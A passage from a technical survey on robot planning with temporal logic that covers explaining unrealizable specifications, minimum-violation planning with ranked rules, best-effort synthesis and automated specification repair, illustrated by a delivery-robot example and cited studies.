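Raman and Kress-Gazit's software highlights the sentences involved and reports that the environment can force the robot to break a safety rule. To show how, it lets the user play the robot in a game. At each step, the software sets the sensor signals according to the counterstrategy, and the user then chooses a room on a map and switches the robot's actions on or off. The software blacks out forbidden rooms and rejects forbidden actions. In the hide-and-seek example, the user loses almost immediately.

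The game is more useful for a livelock, because no finite list of moves can prove that the robot will never reach its goal. In the fire-fighting example, the user moves from the deck to the bedroom and back, and the signals change each time to block the way. After a few moves the position repeats, and the user can see the pattern. The later work on cores extended the game to show a user who tries a forbidden move which sentence forbids it.

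The hide-and-seek specification becomes realizable once its author adds assumptions about which signals can occur in each role. One such assumption is that the robot neither finds the other player nor is found while it is counting. *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017) describes a robot that derives such assumptions from a counterstrategy and asks the user to confirm them.

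Contradictory assumptions about the environment can also hide requirements that the robot cannot meet. These specifications have the form "if the assumptions hold, the robot meets its requirements", which is true of any behaviour if the assumptions contradict each other. In an example from Raman and Kress-Gazit, the robot must visit the porch and must never be there, and the environment is assumed to be one where the whistle both sounds and does not sound at every step. The software produces a controller, but it leaves the robot in its starting position for ever. Raman and Kress-Gazit therefore check the assumptions as well and warn the user if the controller does nothing.

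### Explanations in ordinary language

*Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) combined core-finding with a system that accepts instructions in English, using a hospital robot assistant as its example. *Provably correct reactive control from natural language* (Lignos, Raman and colleagues) later extended the explanations to unrealizable instructions. The system records how it turned each sentence into formulas, so it can trace the formulas in a core back to the user's words.

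One set of instructions for the hospital robot leads to a deadlock:

- Don't activate your camera in any restricted area.
- Avoid the lounge.
- Start in the central hall.
- Always activate your camera.

Every room is restricted except the lounge, the closet and the kitchen. The robot starts in a restricted hall and must have its camera on at the next step, but the only unrestricted room it can reach in one move is the lounge. All four instructions are part of the core. Without the second, for example, the robot could move into the lounge as it turned the camera on. The first instruction produces a separate rule for every restricted area, but the system's reply mentions only the three halls that matter.

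Another set leads to a livelock. The robot starts in the closet and has to carry meals from the kitchen to all the patients' rooms without entering any public room. The central hall counts as public, and the robot cannot reach all the patients without crossing it. The system explains one unreachable goal at a time, in this case the delivery to room 1, so the user does not immediately learn how many patients the robot cannot reach.

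"Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen" are unrealizable together, because the person being followed might walk into the kitchen. In this case, the system starts the game and puts the person in the kitchen. When the user tries to make the robot follow, the system explains that the second instruction forbids the move.

The system explains only conflicts in the logic. If a robot cannot complete its task because it moves too fast to stay within a narrow gap, as in the example from Kim and colleagues, the system cannot explain why.

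### Do the explanations help people?

Lignos and colleagues tested their system on people, but did not test its explanations of failure. Fourteen participants played a video game in which they told a simulated robot to search rooms and defuse bombs. The system understood 94% of the 559 commands analysed, and all the participants completed their missions. Researchers wrote the hospital instructions and the hide-and-seek and fire-fighting specifications as worked examples. None of these studies measured whether a core or a game helps someone correct a specification.

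In the neighbouring field of planning, *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (2019) presents a method for explaining why a task has no solution. Many plans have to pass through certain subgoals whatever route they take. The method finds these subgoals in a simplified, solvable version of the task and reports the first one that is unreachable in the real task. It also gives the user any facts that the simplified version left out. The method can also handle LTL constraints on the plan.

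For the delivery robot, a simplified version could ignore the two prohibitions. In that version, every route to the office goes through either the wet cell or staff room A, so the explanation would be that the robot has to enter one of them but its rules forbid both. This is easier to follow than a list of three requirements because it shows where the robot gets stuck.

The study recruited people online and showed them a conversation about delivering a package. One person suggests an alternative plan, and the other has to explain why it is impossible. Participants chose their preferred explanation from three options.

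In the first experiment, 95% of the 39 valid responses were for a short explanation based on the unreachable subgoal rather than a list of several failed plans. In the second, 75% of the 60 valid responses were for an explanation that mentioned the subgoal rather than one that only described how a single plan fails. But two of the three options mentioned the subgoal, so random choices would have given about 67%, and 60 responses are too few to reliably distinguish 75% from that. The first result is much more convincing, although both experiments measured which explanations people preferred, not whether they understood the problem or could fix it.

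The method can also be slow, because it has to solve many planning problems to find one explanation. Average running times on eight sets of test problems ranged from 8 seconds to 34 minutes.

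## Which requirements should give way when not all can be met?

Software can leave an impossible specification unchanged and look for the behaviour that violates it least, but a person has to decide what "least" means. The delivery robot can satisfy any two of its three rules, so its route depends on which rule the building manager considers least important. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a survey, calls this minimum-violation synthesis and justifies it on the grounds that safety rules often differ in importance and no system can guarantee all of them under all conditions.

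### One reward per formula

Tůmová and colleagues attach a reward to each formula. A trace's total reward is the sum of the rewards for the formulas it satisfies, and the planner searches for a trace with the highest total. The method assumes that the robot's moves always succeed, because the planner picks a single trace in advance.

Tůmová and colleagues build one weighted automaton and search its product with the map once, rather than searching separately for a trace that satisfies each subset of the formulas, which can take 2^n searches for n formulas. The automaton has a neutral layer and one layer for each formula. In each round, a run leaves the neutral layer, passes through the layers of some of the formulas, and returns. It earns a formula's reward by entering that formula's layer, but it can leave the layer only by visiting the formula's accepting states. A run can therefore keep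 earning a reward forever only if its trace satisfies the formula. The run's value is the highest single-round total that it earns infinitely often.

Suppose the rewards are 4 for G ¬wet, 2 for G ¬staff and 1 for F office. A robot that goes through the staff rooms and stays in the office can earn 4 + 1 = 5 in every round. If its run entered the layer for G ¬staff after step 2, it would be stuck there, because no later step can make that formula true.

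The search takes time proportional to |P| log |P|, where |P| is the size of the product, which grows linearly with the size of the map and exponentially with the total length of the formulas. The saving over 2^n separate searches is less than a factor of 2^n, because most subsets take much less time to search than the full set. For ten formulas with three operators each, the published worst-case bounds for all 1,024 searches add up to about three times the bound for the largest one. Each formula whose automaton can get stuck, such as G ¬wet, also doubles the bound for the single automaton. The advantage may therefore disappear for specifications with many prohibitions, at least in the worst case. Tůmová and colleagues point out that real automata are often far smaller than these bounds, but they report no running times for either approach.

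Rewards can also express a strict order of priority. If n formulas are numbered from most to least important, formula i gets the reward 2^(n−i). With three formulas, the rewards are 4, 2 and 1. Each reward is larger than all the later ones combined, so the planner never gives up a formula to satisfy any number of less important ones.

| Order, most important first | Stay at the dock | Staff route | Wet route | Robot's choice |
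|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet, staff, office | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | stay |
| office, wet, staff | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 1 = 5 | staff route |
| office, staff, wet | 1 + 2 = 3 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | wet route |

Each of these behaviours breaks exactly one rule, so the robot always breaks the rule ranked last. If a manager ranks both prohibitions first out of caution, the robot does nothing.

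Rewards need not follow a strict order. In an example from Tůmová and colleagues, three vehicles have to rescue three captured units. Each rescue is worth 10 and each vehicle that returns is worth 1. The best plan sacrifices one aerial vehicle and rescues two of the units. With these rewards, the planner would also give up the other aerial vehicle if that saved the third unit. Someone had to decide that a unit is worth ten vehicles, since the formulas don't determine that ratio.

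### Counting time instead of rules

Under this scoring, a rule has no further effect once the robot has broken it. If a robot enters staff room A on its way to the office, staying there for an hour does not worsen its score. *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013) therefore also considers how long a violation lasts. The robot must reach a goal but may temporarily break safety rules on the way. The algorithm finds a motion that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, and for the shortest time.

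Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, extend this work from discrete maps to vehicles that move continuously. They measure how badly a trace breaks a rule by deleting steps until the rest satisfies the rule. Each deleted step has a weight, its duration multiplied by the rule's priority, and the "level of unsafety" is the lowest total weight that must be deleted. The designer sorts the rules into classes. The planner adds up the weights within each class and compares plans on the most important class first, turning to the next class only if there is a tie. Among plans with the same level of unsafety, it chooses the quickest.

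Suppose each of the delivery robot's steps lasts one unit of time. The wet route then requires one deletion, and the staff route requires two. The robot can no longer stay at the dock, because it must reach the goal.

| How the two prohibitions compare | Cost of wet route | Cost of staff route | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class, equal priority | 1 | 2 | wet route |
| Same class, priority 3 for wet and 1 for staff | 3 | 2 | staff route |
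| Wet in the more important class | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | staff route |

Counting steps equally therefore sends the robot through the water, whereas ranking the rules in the order office, wet, staff sent it through the staff rooms. A manager who wants the staff route can put the wet rule in a higher class than the staff rule, or give it more than twice the staff rule's priority. The second solution depends on the floor plan, because a priority of 3 would no longer be enough if there were four staff rooms in a row instead of two.

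Reyes Castro and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated car with three classes of rules. The first class forbids driving on the pavement and the second forbids crossing a solid centre line. The third contains two rules, "drive in the correct direction", with priority 1, and "do not cross a dotted centre line", with priority 10. In one test, two obstacles blocked the car's lane. Without the dotted-line rule, the car returned to its lane between the obstacles, but with the rule it stayed on the wrong side of the road until it had passed both. The two options were close, with a level of unsafety of 84.1 for staying on the wrong side and 87.4 for returning. Giving the dotted-line rule a priority of 5 instead of 10 would have reversed the choice.

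The researchers also ran the planner on a self-driving golf cart on a Singapore campus. The cart, travelling at about 10 km/h, moved into the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car and then returned to its own lane.

### Twelve ranked rules for a car

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict order to a much longer list of twelve rules. The car's own speed and steering limits come first, followed by avoiding collisions and making way for ambulances. Staying in lane is sixth, and keeping to the schedule is last. Because the paper uses STL, its planner can measure how far a car is outside its lane.

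A strict order over measurements can be too sensitive. Suppose one plan violates the first rule by 3.005 and the second by 100, while another violates them by 3.006 and 2. Under a strict order, the first plan is preferred because it violates the first rule by 0.001 less. Halder and colleagues therefore round each violation to one of a limited number of levels, so that tiny differences disappear.

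Rounding also lets the planner combine all the violations into a single whole number, with the most important rule in the leading binary digits. In a small example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle and has three rules, ranked in this order: avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane. The planner multiplies their violation levels by 32, 4 and 1 and adds the results. A plan that overtakes and returns to its lane has levels 0, 1 and 1, which total 5. A plan that stays in the lane and makes little progress has levels 0, 5 and 0, which total 20. A plan with a collision scores 48. The planner then looks for the plan with the smallest number. This is the same idea as the rewards 4, 2 and 1, extended to rules that a plan can break to different degrees. For the full list of rules, the number has 52 binary digits.

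Halder and colleagues compared this with the usual method, which minimises the violation of the most important rule, fixes the result, and moves on to the next rule. They used 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios from the public CommonRoad collection. The usual method found no acceptable plan in 51.3% of them. In the others, the two methods found plans of almost the same quality, but the new one took 0.38 seconds on average and the usual one 4.9 seconds. In one longer simulation, the car made a new plan after every 0.2 seconds of driving, and the new method would have to be about twice as fast to keep up with that in real traffic. Neither method guarantees the best plan, because both choose from a random sample.

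The choice of measure affected the car's behaviour. Under a measure of only the greatest distance from the lane, a car that returns to its lane after overtaking scores no better than one that stays out. Under one measure of only time, the car in the longer simulation drove off the road and never came back. Halder and colleagues combine distance and time, using a weight to set the balance between them.

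The ranking can also have effects that are easy to overlook. In the small example, the car overtakes because progress ranks above staying in lane. In the list of twelve, staying in lane ranks above the schedule, and the rule about keeping up with traffic does not apply behind a slow vehicle, so a car behind a broken-down vehicle should wait. Similarly, the delivery robot stays at its dock when both prohibitions outrank the delivery.

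### Hard and soft requirements

A designer can also divide the requirements into hard ones, which every behaviour must satisfy, and soft ones, which may give way. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2019), in *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, look for a controller that satisfies the hard requirements whatever the environment does, and satisfies the soft ones as well as possible. They call this problem maximum realizability. Each soft requirement has the form G φ, where φ is itself a safety formula, and the controller can satisfy it to four degrees:

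- φ holds at every step (G φ).
- φ holds at every step from some point on (F G φ).
- φ holds infinitely often (G F φ).
- None of these is guaranteed.

In one example, a restaurant robot must keep serving the VIP area and should never enter the staff office, but the key to the VIP area is in the office. A robot that fetches the key once reaches the second degree. A robot that keeps returning to the office reaches only the third, so the first robot is better.

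For the delivery robot, suppose F office is hard and the two prohibitions are soft. Either route satisfies one prohibition completely and the other from some point on, so the two routes tie, even if one takes a single forbidden step and the other takes two. The degrees of satisfaction do matter if the robot has to travel between the dock and the office forever, because always using the same route keeps one prohibition intact, whereas alternating breaks both repeatedly.

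A specification with several soft requirements needs a rule for combining their degrees of satisfaction. Suppose the restaurant robot should serve each of two tables one step after any request, but cannot be at both at once. It could serve each table promptly some of the time, or always serve the first table promptly and neglect the second. Dimitrova and colleagues first count the requirements that hold at least infinitely often, which favours serving both tables some of the time. Starting instead with the requirements that hold completely would favour neglecting the second table. They consider both approaches reasonable and say that the best choice depends on the application.

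Each of the n soft requirements can be met to one of four degrees, which gives 4^n combinations. Instead of trying each one, the software gives the whole problem to a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies every hard condition and maximizes the total weight of the other conditions it satisfies. The software limits the size of the controllers it searches for, then gradually raises the limit. The size that would guarantee the best result is usually far too large to reach, so in practice the user accepts the best controller within the size limit reached.

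Other methods measure partial satisfaction differently. According to Dimitrova and colleagues, Morteza Lahijanian and others have the user set a penalty for violating each atomic proposition, and then compute the plan with the lowest penalty for a co-safe formula. A later method by Lahijanian's group, for unknown environments, maximises the number of soft requirements the robot satisfies. A user can also list acceptable substitutes for parts of a task, which amounts to changing the specification.

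### When chance or an opponent intervenes

In an MDP, a policy satisfies each formula only with some probability. Tůmová and colleagues describe an earlier method by Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis that multiplies each formula's reward by the probability of satisfying it and maximises the total. The rewards 4, 2 and 1 then no longer enforce strict priority. A policy that is certain to satisfy the most important formula but never satisfies the others scores 4. The method would instead choose a policy that satisfies the most important formula with probability 0.9 and is certain to satisfy the other two, because it scores 3.6 + 2 + 1 = 6.6.

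Bruno Lacerda, David Parker and Nick Hawes rank the objectives. For a co-safe task in a known MDP, their policies first maximise the probability of finishing the task, then maximise progress if the robot cannot finish, and finally minimise the expected time or cost. For example, a robot that should visit five offices and finds one locked would still visit the other four. *Minimum Violation Control Synthesis on Cyber-Physical Systems under Attacks* (Niu, Fu and Clark, 2018) describes how to find a controller that preserves the most important tasks in a random system that an attacker also tries to disrupt.

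An unpredictable environment also raises the question of whether the robot should commit in advance. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot with five equally valuable goals, one for visiting each of rooms 1 to 5. One path always leads to room 1. On the other, the environment determines whether the robot can visit rooms 2 and 3 or rooms 4 and 5.

- "Max-guarantee" synthesis maximises the value of the goals that the robot can promise before it starts. It chooses the path to room 1.
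- "Max-observation" synthesis maximises the value that the robot is sure to achieve on every run, even if the goals differ between runs. It chooses the other path, which always leads to two rooms.
- "Incremental" max-observation synthesis also takes advantage of luck along the way. If the robot has visited room 2 and discovers that it can reach both 4 and 5 from there, it goes to those rooms instead of room 3 and visits three in total.

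A promise to visit a particular room matters if someone is waiting there, while a cleaning robot might as well visit as many rooms as it can. All three problems are in the same complexity class as ordinary LTLf synthesis. Cao and colleagues adapted benchmarks from a synthesis competition, and their software solved a large share of them within the time limit.

### Best-effort strategies

These methods aim to satisfy only part of the specification. Benjamin Aminof and others introduced best-effort synthesis, which keeps the whole specification as the goal and looks for a best-effort strategy, meaning one that no other strategy strictly dominates. One strategy strictly dominates another if it succeeds against every environment that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) repeats the original result that a best-effort strategy always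 exists.

In the earlier example, the staff can lock the door between rooms A and B, so G ¬wet ∧ F office is unrealizable. A robot that waits at the dock always fails, while one that goes to room A and tries the door at every step succeeds if it ever finds the door open, so the second strategy strictly dominates the first. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) points out that a best-effort strategy also adapts, ensuring success if the environment happens to bring it within the agent's control. When some strategy can guarantee success from the start, the best-effort strategies are exactly those that guarantee it.

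*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) contrasts best-effort strategies, which improve the chances of meeting the requirements in a friendly environment, with robust synthesis, which tries to satisfy them as well as possible in the worst one. The difference matters at the locked door if the delivery outranks dry wheels. The robot can guarantee the delivery either by driving straight through the wet cell or by trying the door first and using the wet route only if the door is locked. A planner that compares only guarantees ranks the two strategies equally, even if the staff rarely lock the door.

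Best-effort synthesis does not help with the original three rules. No strategy satisfies all of them on this floor under any circumstances, so no strategy dominates another. Waiting at the dock, driving through the water and parking in a staff room forever all count as best-effort strategies. When a specification is infeasible, choosing between strategies requires a ranking of the requirements or a measure of violation.

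### Do weights bring back the problem of choosing rewards?

Researchers turned to LTL partly because rewards are hard to choose well. Attaching rewards to formulas seems to bring back some of that difficulty, but it avoids the problem in the example from Littman and colleagues, where the agent was penalised again at every step in a bad state. When the reward belongs to a whole formula, the agent gains or loses it only once. Measuring violations by time, however, brings back the repeated penalty, and with it the dependence on the floor plan.

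In other respects the objection holds. The car's behaviour between the two obstacles depended on a priority of 10 that the researchers chose by hand. Halder and colleagues argue that weights depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misinterpret and often need rescaling to be comparable. Dimitrova and colleagues add that when a method optimises a weighted sum, the user has to inspect the resulting controller to learn how well it satisfies each requirement. Their method instead produces a formula containing the weakened version of each requirement that the controller guarantees.

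The usual reply is that the user can rank the requirements instead of assigning them numbers. A ranking requires much less information, since three rules can be ranked in only six ways. If the specification has a single core, the user only has to name the least important requirement in it. A ranking also keeps its meaning when the floor plan changes.

It also prevents several minor rules from together outweighing a major one. Suppose the manager adds the night rule, "never leave the dock", and assigns a reward of 3 to the delivery and 2 to each of the three prohibitions. Staying at the dock scores 6 and either route scores 5, so the robot stays even though the delivery has the highest single reward. With the strict rewards of 8 for the delivery, 4 for wet, 2 for staff and 1 for the night rule, staying scores 7 and the staff route scores 12, so the robot takes the staff route.

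Some users would prefer the first result. Under a strict order, no amount of a lesser harm can outweigh the smallest amount of a greater one, so a robot that ranks dry wheels above privacy would spend all day in the staff rooms to avoid a single wet step. Designers who want to soften the order have to introduce numbers again. Reyes Castro and colleagues use weights within a class. Halder and colleagues set the range of each violation by hand and leave automating this to future work.

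Ordering the rules therefore works well for deciding which rule should give way, but poorly for deciding how far it should. Halder, Reyes Castro, Tůmová and their colleagues did not test whether users can predict what a robot will do from the order they give it. The two lists of driving rules suggest that such predictions can be difficult, since moving one rule changes whether the car overtakes or waits.

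### Can a safety rule be negotiable?

To choose which requirements should give way, a designer has to consider what harm violating each one would cause. The formal label is not enough to decide this, because "never enter a staff room" is a safety property even if the rule is only a matter of courtesy.

Reyes Castro and colleagues leave obstacles out of the ranking, and their planner discards any path that runs into one. Halder and colleagues rank avoiding collisions second. Their planner should accept a collision only if it finds no way to avoid one within the car's speed and steering limits. However, it records only whether a collision occurs, so if every available plan includes one, it treats a light bump and a serious crash as equal and chooses between them on lower-ranked rules. The method allows finer levels of severity, and a designer who ranks collisions at all would have good reason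 to use them.

One argument against trading safety rules is that the conflict may not be real. If the robot's map leaves out a dry passage, a planner that requires all three rules reports failure, and someone may then check the map and find the mistake. A minimum-violation planner sends the robot through the staff rooms, and the mistake can go unnoticed. A mistranslated rule can have the same effect. A missed delivery is also easier to put right than a forbidden step, because the robot can still deliver the parcel late but cannot undo the step.

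This favours letting the delivery give way when the robot can wait without causing harm. It is less convincing when a car is blocking an ambulance, because staying in lane may be more dangerous than leaving it. Tůmová and colleagues make a similar point about a car that has to leave its lane to pass a parked car.

A shield has to follow the same division between hard and soft rules as the planner. If the planner may give up G ¬staff but the shield still enforces it, the shield will stop the robot in the hall.

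Halder and colleagues use their planner only after other options fail. The car first looks for a plan that satisfies every rule. If that fails, it can try to repair the plan before computing one that deliberately breaks a rule. The researchers recommend that a safety operator or an automated check approve any such plan. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The delivery robot has an easy fail-safe, since it can wait at its dock while the manager decides whether it may use the staff rooms.

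## How can the specification itself be changed?

If a planner breaks the delivery robot's least important rule, the specification remains impossible to satisfy, and the robot breaks the same rule on every run. Revision instead replaces the specification with one that the robot can satisfy. Software can search for a replacement, but it needs a measure of how close each candidate is to what the user wanted. A poor measure can favour a specification under which the robot never delivers anything.

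### The closest specification that works

Kim and colleagues call this the minimal revision problem. When a robot cannot satisfy a specification automaton, the task is to find the closest one that it can satisfy. Each transition of the automaton has a condition on the current label, made up of propositions and negated propositions. A revision may only delete propositions or negated propositions from these conditions. It cannot add states or transitions, or an alternative such as "or the camera is on", because an alternative would bring in something the user never mentioned. The distance from the original is the number of deletions.

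A two-state automaton is enough for the delivery robot. A run must reach "done" and stay there, and it fails if no condition matches the next label.

| Transition | Condition |
|---|---|
| Not yet → not yet | ¬wet ∧ ¬staff |
| Not yet → done | ¬wet ∧ ¬staff ∧ office |
| Done → done | ¬wet ∧ ¬staff |

Three different revisions make the specification feasible with a single deletion:

- Without ¬wet in the first row, the robot can take the wet route.
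- Without ¬staff in the first row, it can go through the staff rooms. One deletion covers both rooms, because the robot uses the same transition in each.
- Without *office* in the second row, it can stay at the dock and still count as done.

All three are at distance 1, so the measure cannot rank them. Ties also occur in Kim and colleagues' examples. In one, a fast robot has to visit three areas and return without re-entering the first. This specification has three minimal revisions, and the software returned one that drops the visit to the third area.

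The first revision in the list is F(office ∧ G ¬wet). The robot may get wet on the way, but it must reach the office at some step and stay dry from then on. This changes the specification less than dropping G ¬wet, which would take three deletions.

The distance also depends on how the automaton is built. Suppose it also recorded whether the number of steps so far was odd or even. It would accept exactly the same traces. But the robot is in the staff rooms at steps 2 and 3, so the staff route would now need two deletions, while the wet route would still need one. The wet route would then have the smaller distance because of a detail that doesn't matter to the building manager.

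### Why the search is hard

If software could unblock each forbidden move in the product separately, it could solve the problem easily by giving blocked moves a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0, then running Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard way to find a shortest path. But one deletion unblocks every move that depends on the same condition, as with the two staff rooms, so the weight of a move depends on which deletions the path has already made.

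Kim and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even when revisions can only delete. Checking a proposed revision is quick, but every known method of finding the best one can take exponential time. They prove this by turning a well-known logic puzzle into a route. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "x or not y or not z".

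The route first passes one fork for each variable, with a blocked branch for "true" and another for "false". Opening a branch takes one change, and the same change opens a gate in every clause that this choice satisfies. The route must then pass through an open gate in every clause. With n variables, every complete route requires at least n changes, and a route that requires exactly n exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

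### A fast method and where it fails

Kim and colleagues' heuristic adapts Dijkstra's algorithm. For each state of the product, it stores the smallest set of deletions found so far that makes the state reachable, and it always continues from the state with the smallest set. It looks for a path to an accepting state and then for a loop back to that state. The heuristic runs in polynomial time and finds a valid revision whenever one exists, though not always the smallest.

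The heuristic can make more deletions than necessary because it stores only one set of deletions per state. Suppose two paths lead to the same junction, one with deletions 1 and 2 and the other with deletions 1 and 3, and the rest of the route needs deletions 3 and 4. The two sets are the same size, so the heuristic keeps whichever it found first. If it keeps 1 and 2, the total is four deletions, although three would have been enough.

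The loss can be arbitrarily large. In another of their examples, the route has a series of obstacles. The robot can pass each obstacle with either one deletion that helps only there or two deletions that clear every obstacle. The heuristic always chooses the single deletion because it adds fewer deletions at that point. With 20 obstacles and one deletion that every route needs, it makes 21 deletions where three would be enough.

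Such cases were rare in tests on 1,200 random problems, 200 at each of six sizes. An exhaustive search solved 1,007 of them within its eight-hour limit. The heuristic was optimal on all of these at three of the sizes. At each of the other three, it failed to find an optimal revision at least once, and its worst revision was a third larger than necessary. The published averages imply only one such failure among the 200 smallest problems.

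The 193 unsolved problems are probably the harder ones. At the largest size, the exhaustive search never returned more than five deletions, while the heuristic returned up to 30. The tests cannot show how many of the heuristic's deletions were necessary. The heuristic was much faster at that size, averaging about two seconds compared with 36 minutes for the exhaustive search.

A user may also find the suggested revision hard to interpret, because it applies to the automaton, not the formula. One robot had to collect data from three places in a fixed order and upload it. After 15 minutes, the software suggested deleting g3, the proposition for one of the places, which occurs many times in the formula. Kim and colleagues had to modify the program that translates formulas into automata to find out which occurrences the suggestion referred to.

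### Substitutions that the user has listed

A later version of Kim and Fainekos's method takes account of how strongly the user cares about each proposition. A user can also state acceptable changes directly. In an example from Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025), in *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, a robot has to fetch bread and ice cream from a supermarket. The user lists three alternatives:

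- buy the bread at the nearest bakery, with a penalty of 5
- buy the ice cream at the nearest shop, with a penalty of 7
- leave out the ice cream, with a penalty of 12

The planner minimises the distance travelled plus the penalties, which the designer can scale up or down. Without scaling, a robot that finds no ice cream at the supermarket will go to the shop if this adds less than 5 to its journey, and otherwise will leave out the ice cream. The list has no entry for leaving out the bread, so if the supermarket and the bakery are both closed, the planner reports that the task is infeasible.

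Kamale and colleagues intend the robot to use an alternative only when it has to, but the sum they minimise does not ensure this. For a robot that needs only bread, the bakery gives a lower total whenever it shortens the journey by more than 5, even if the supermarket is open. To give the original request precedence, a designer has to make the penalties large compared with the distances.

In the delivery robot example, the manager might accept a handover in the hall instead of the office. Adding a proposition for the hall would allow the specification to require that delivery, which the robot could make without breaking either prohibition. Ranking the three rules or deleting parts of them could not produce this solution, because the hall does not appear in any of them.

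The method comes from Kamale, Karyofylli and Vasile (2021), in *Automata-based Optimal Planning with Relaxed Specifications*. They translate the list into a third automaton and combine it with the map and the specification automaton, so an ordinary shortest-path search finds the plan with the lowest total weight. The third automaton has memory, so rules can apply to groups of steps. In one test, a car had to spend two time units at a place called T1 and could use T2 instead. The only part of T1 within reach was a no-parking zone. A planner that edited one step at a time drove through T1 for one unit and spent the other at T2, so it completed neither visit. With a rule covering the whole visit, the car spent both units at T2.

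The same framework can weigh a substitution against a delay. When the car could not reach T1 within the required five time units, its options included visiting T5 on time and visiting T1 seven units late. The combined automaton remained manageable even with long lists of rules. With 453 rules and a map of 22 states, the planner needed only 986 of the 19,932 possible combinations.

The 2025 version searches with A\* without building the combination in advance. A\* tries the most promising states first, guided by an estimate of how much of the task remains. Kamale and colleagues tested it on New York's road network, which has 378,040 nodes. The table compares it with an unguided search that always finds an optimal plan. The guidance weight sets how strongly the estimate influences the search.

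| Errands, with substitutions allowed | Guidance weight | Unguided search | Guided search | Extra cost of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in order | 27,000 | 147 s | 114 s | none |
| A choice of two groups | 500 | 234 s | 68 s | 0.1% |
| A choice of two groups | 800 | 234 s | 45 s | 32% |
| Seven, partly in order | 2,000 | 2,957 s | 521 s | 21% |
| Seven, partly in order | 5,000 | 2,957 s | 270 s | 21% |

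On a smaller grid, the guided search always returned solutions within about 1.5 times the optimal cost for the weights tried. This result comes from one map and one task, and no theorem supports it. A suboptimal solution can also ignore the user's preference. In one case, the search used a substitute with a penalty of 5 although the user had offered one with a penalty of 3.

### Editing assumptions as well as requirements

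A specification that is unrealizable because of the environment may need a different kind of change. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an arbiter, a program that grants two processes access to a shared resource. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, but must grant nothing while the resource is unavailable. No arbiter can guarantee both, because the resource might stay unavailable for ever.

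Earlier work proposed two repairs. One adds the assumption that the resource is available infinitely often. The other replaces the rule about availability with a rule that the arbiter must never grant access to both processes at once. Both make the specification realizable, but the second allows the arbiter to grant access to an unavailable resource, and only someone who knows the system can judge whether that is acceptable.

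Brizzio and colleagues' software, AuRUS, can find repairs of both types. It starts with variants of the specification that contain extra assumptions, then repeatedly combines and randomly edits them, keeping the highest-scoring variants. Variants score higher if they are realizable, share many subformulas with the original, and allow similar behaviour.

AuRUS repaired all 26 test specifications in each of ten runs. The average number of repairs per specification ranged from three to more than 600, and was 467 for the arbiter. Other tools mostly propose different repairs. For a lift controller, AuRUS found about 300 repairs and JVTS-Repair found 145, and the two sets had no equivalent repairs in common. There is therefore usually no single natural way to correct an unrealizable specification.

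### Close in form, far in meaning

Brizzio and colleagues acknowledge that a small edit, such as adding one "not", can reverse a formula's meaning. Deletions carry a similar risk. Kim and colleagues' robot arm was supposed to end up with object 2 on top of object 1, but their software found a revision with a single deletion under which the arm never moves object 1.

AuRUS therefore also compares behaviour. Considering only traces up to a certain length, it estimates what share of the traces that satisfy the original also satisfy the revision, and what share of those that satisfy the revision also satisfy the original. It then averages the two shares. This average can be misleading too. The table shows it for the delivery robot's three rules, without the map, for traces of ten steps.

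| Rule dropped | Traces that satisfy the revision | Of these, satisfy the original | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| F office | 1,024 | 1,023 | 99.95% |
| G ¬wet | 1,047,552 | 1,023 | 50.05% |
| G ¬staff | 1,047,552 | 1,023 | 50.05% |

With both prohibitions in force, each step has two possible labels, { } and {office}, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 traces. Only one of them never includes the office. By this measure, dropping the delivery is therefore almost no change, although it adds the trace in which the robot stays at its dock. Counting traces treats all labels as equally likely, so it gives hardly any weight to a goal that random behaviour would usually reach.

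Adding assumptions creates a different problem. A system satisfies its specification whenever an assumption is false, so if the assumption concerns something the system controls, the system can make it false and ignore its requirements. To avoid this, AuRUS initially builds new assumptions only from inputs, and it also checks for assumptions that contradict each other. But its later edits can replace any proposition with any other, so an output could still end up in an assumption.

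An assumption about the environment can also be consistent but false. The delivery robot must stay dry and may find the door between the staff rooms locked. Assuming that the door is never locked makes its task realizable. But once the robot finds the door locked, the assumption has failed, so a controller that then drives through the wet corridor still satisfies the formula.

The assumption "the door is unlocked infinitely often" is safer because finding the door locked any finite number of times doesn't violate it. The controller therefore has to keep the robot dry while it waits, even if it waits forever. A weaker assumption protects the safety rules better, where it is enough.

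### Repair from examples

A user can show the software what the revision should change instead of relying on a general measure of similarity. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) presents ATLAS, which learns a formula from accepted and rejected traces. The user can also restrict the formula's structure and say what to maximise or minimise.

In one example, a robot arm has to reach a green region and avoid a red one, written F green ∧ G ¬red. The designer later decides that it should also visit a blue region, and labels some demonstrations accordingly. ATLAS searches for a formula that fits the labels, keeps as much of the old formula's structure as possible and is otherwise as short as possible. It returns F green ∧ G ¬red ∧ F blue.

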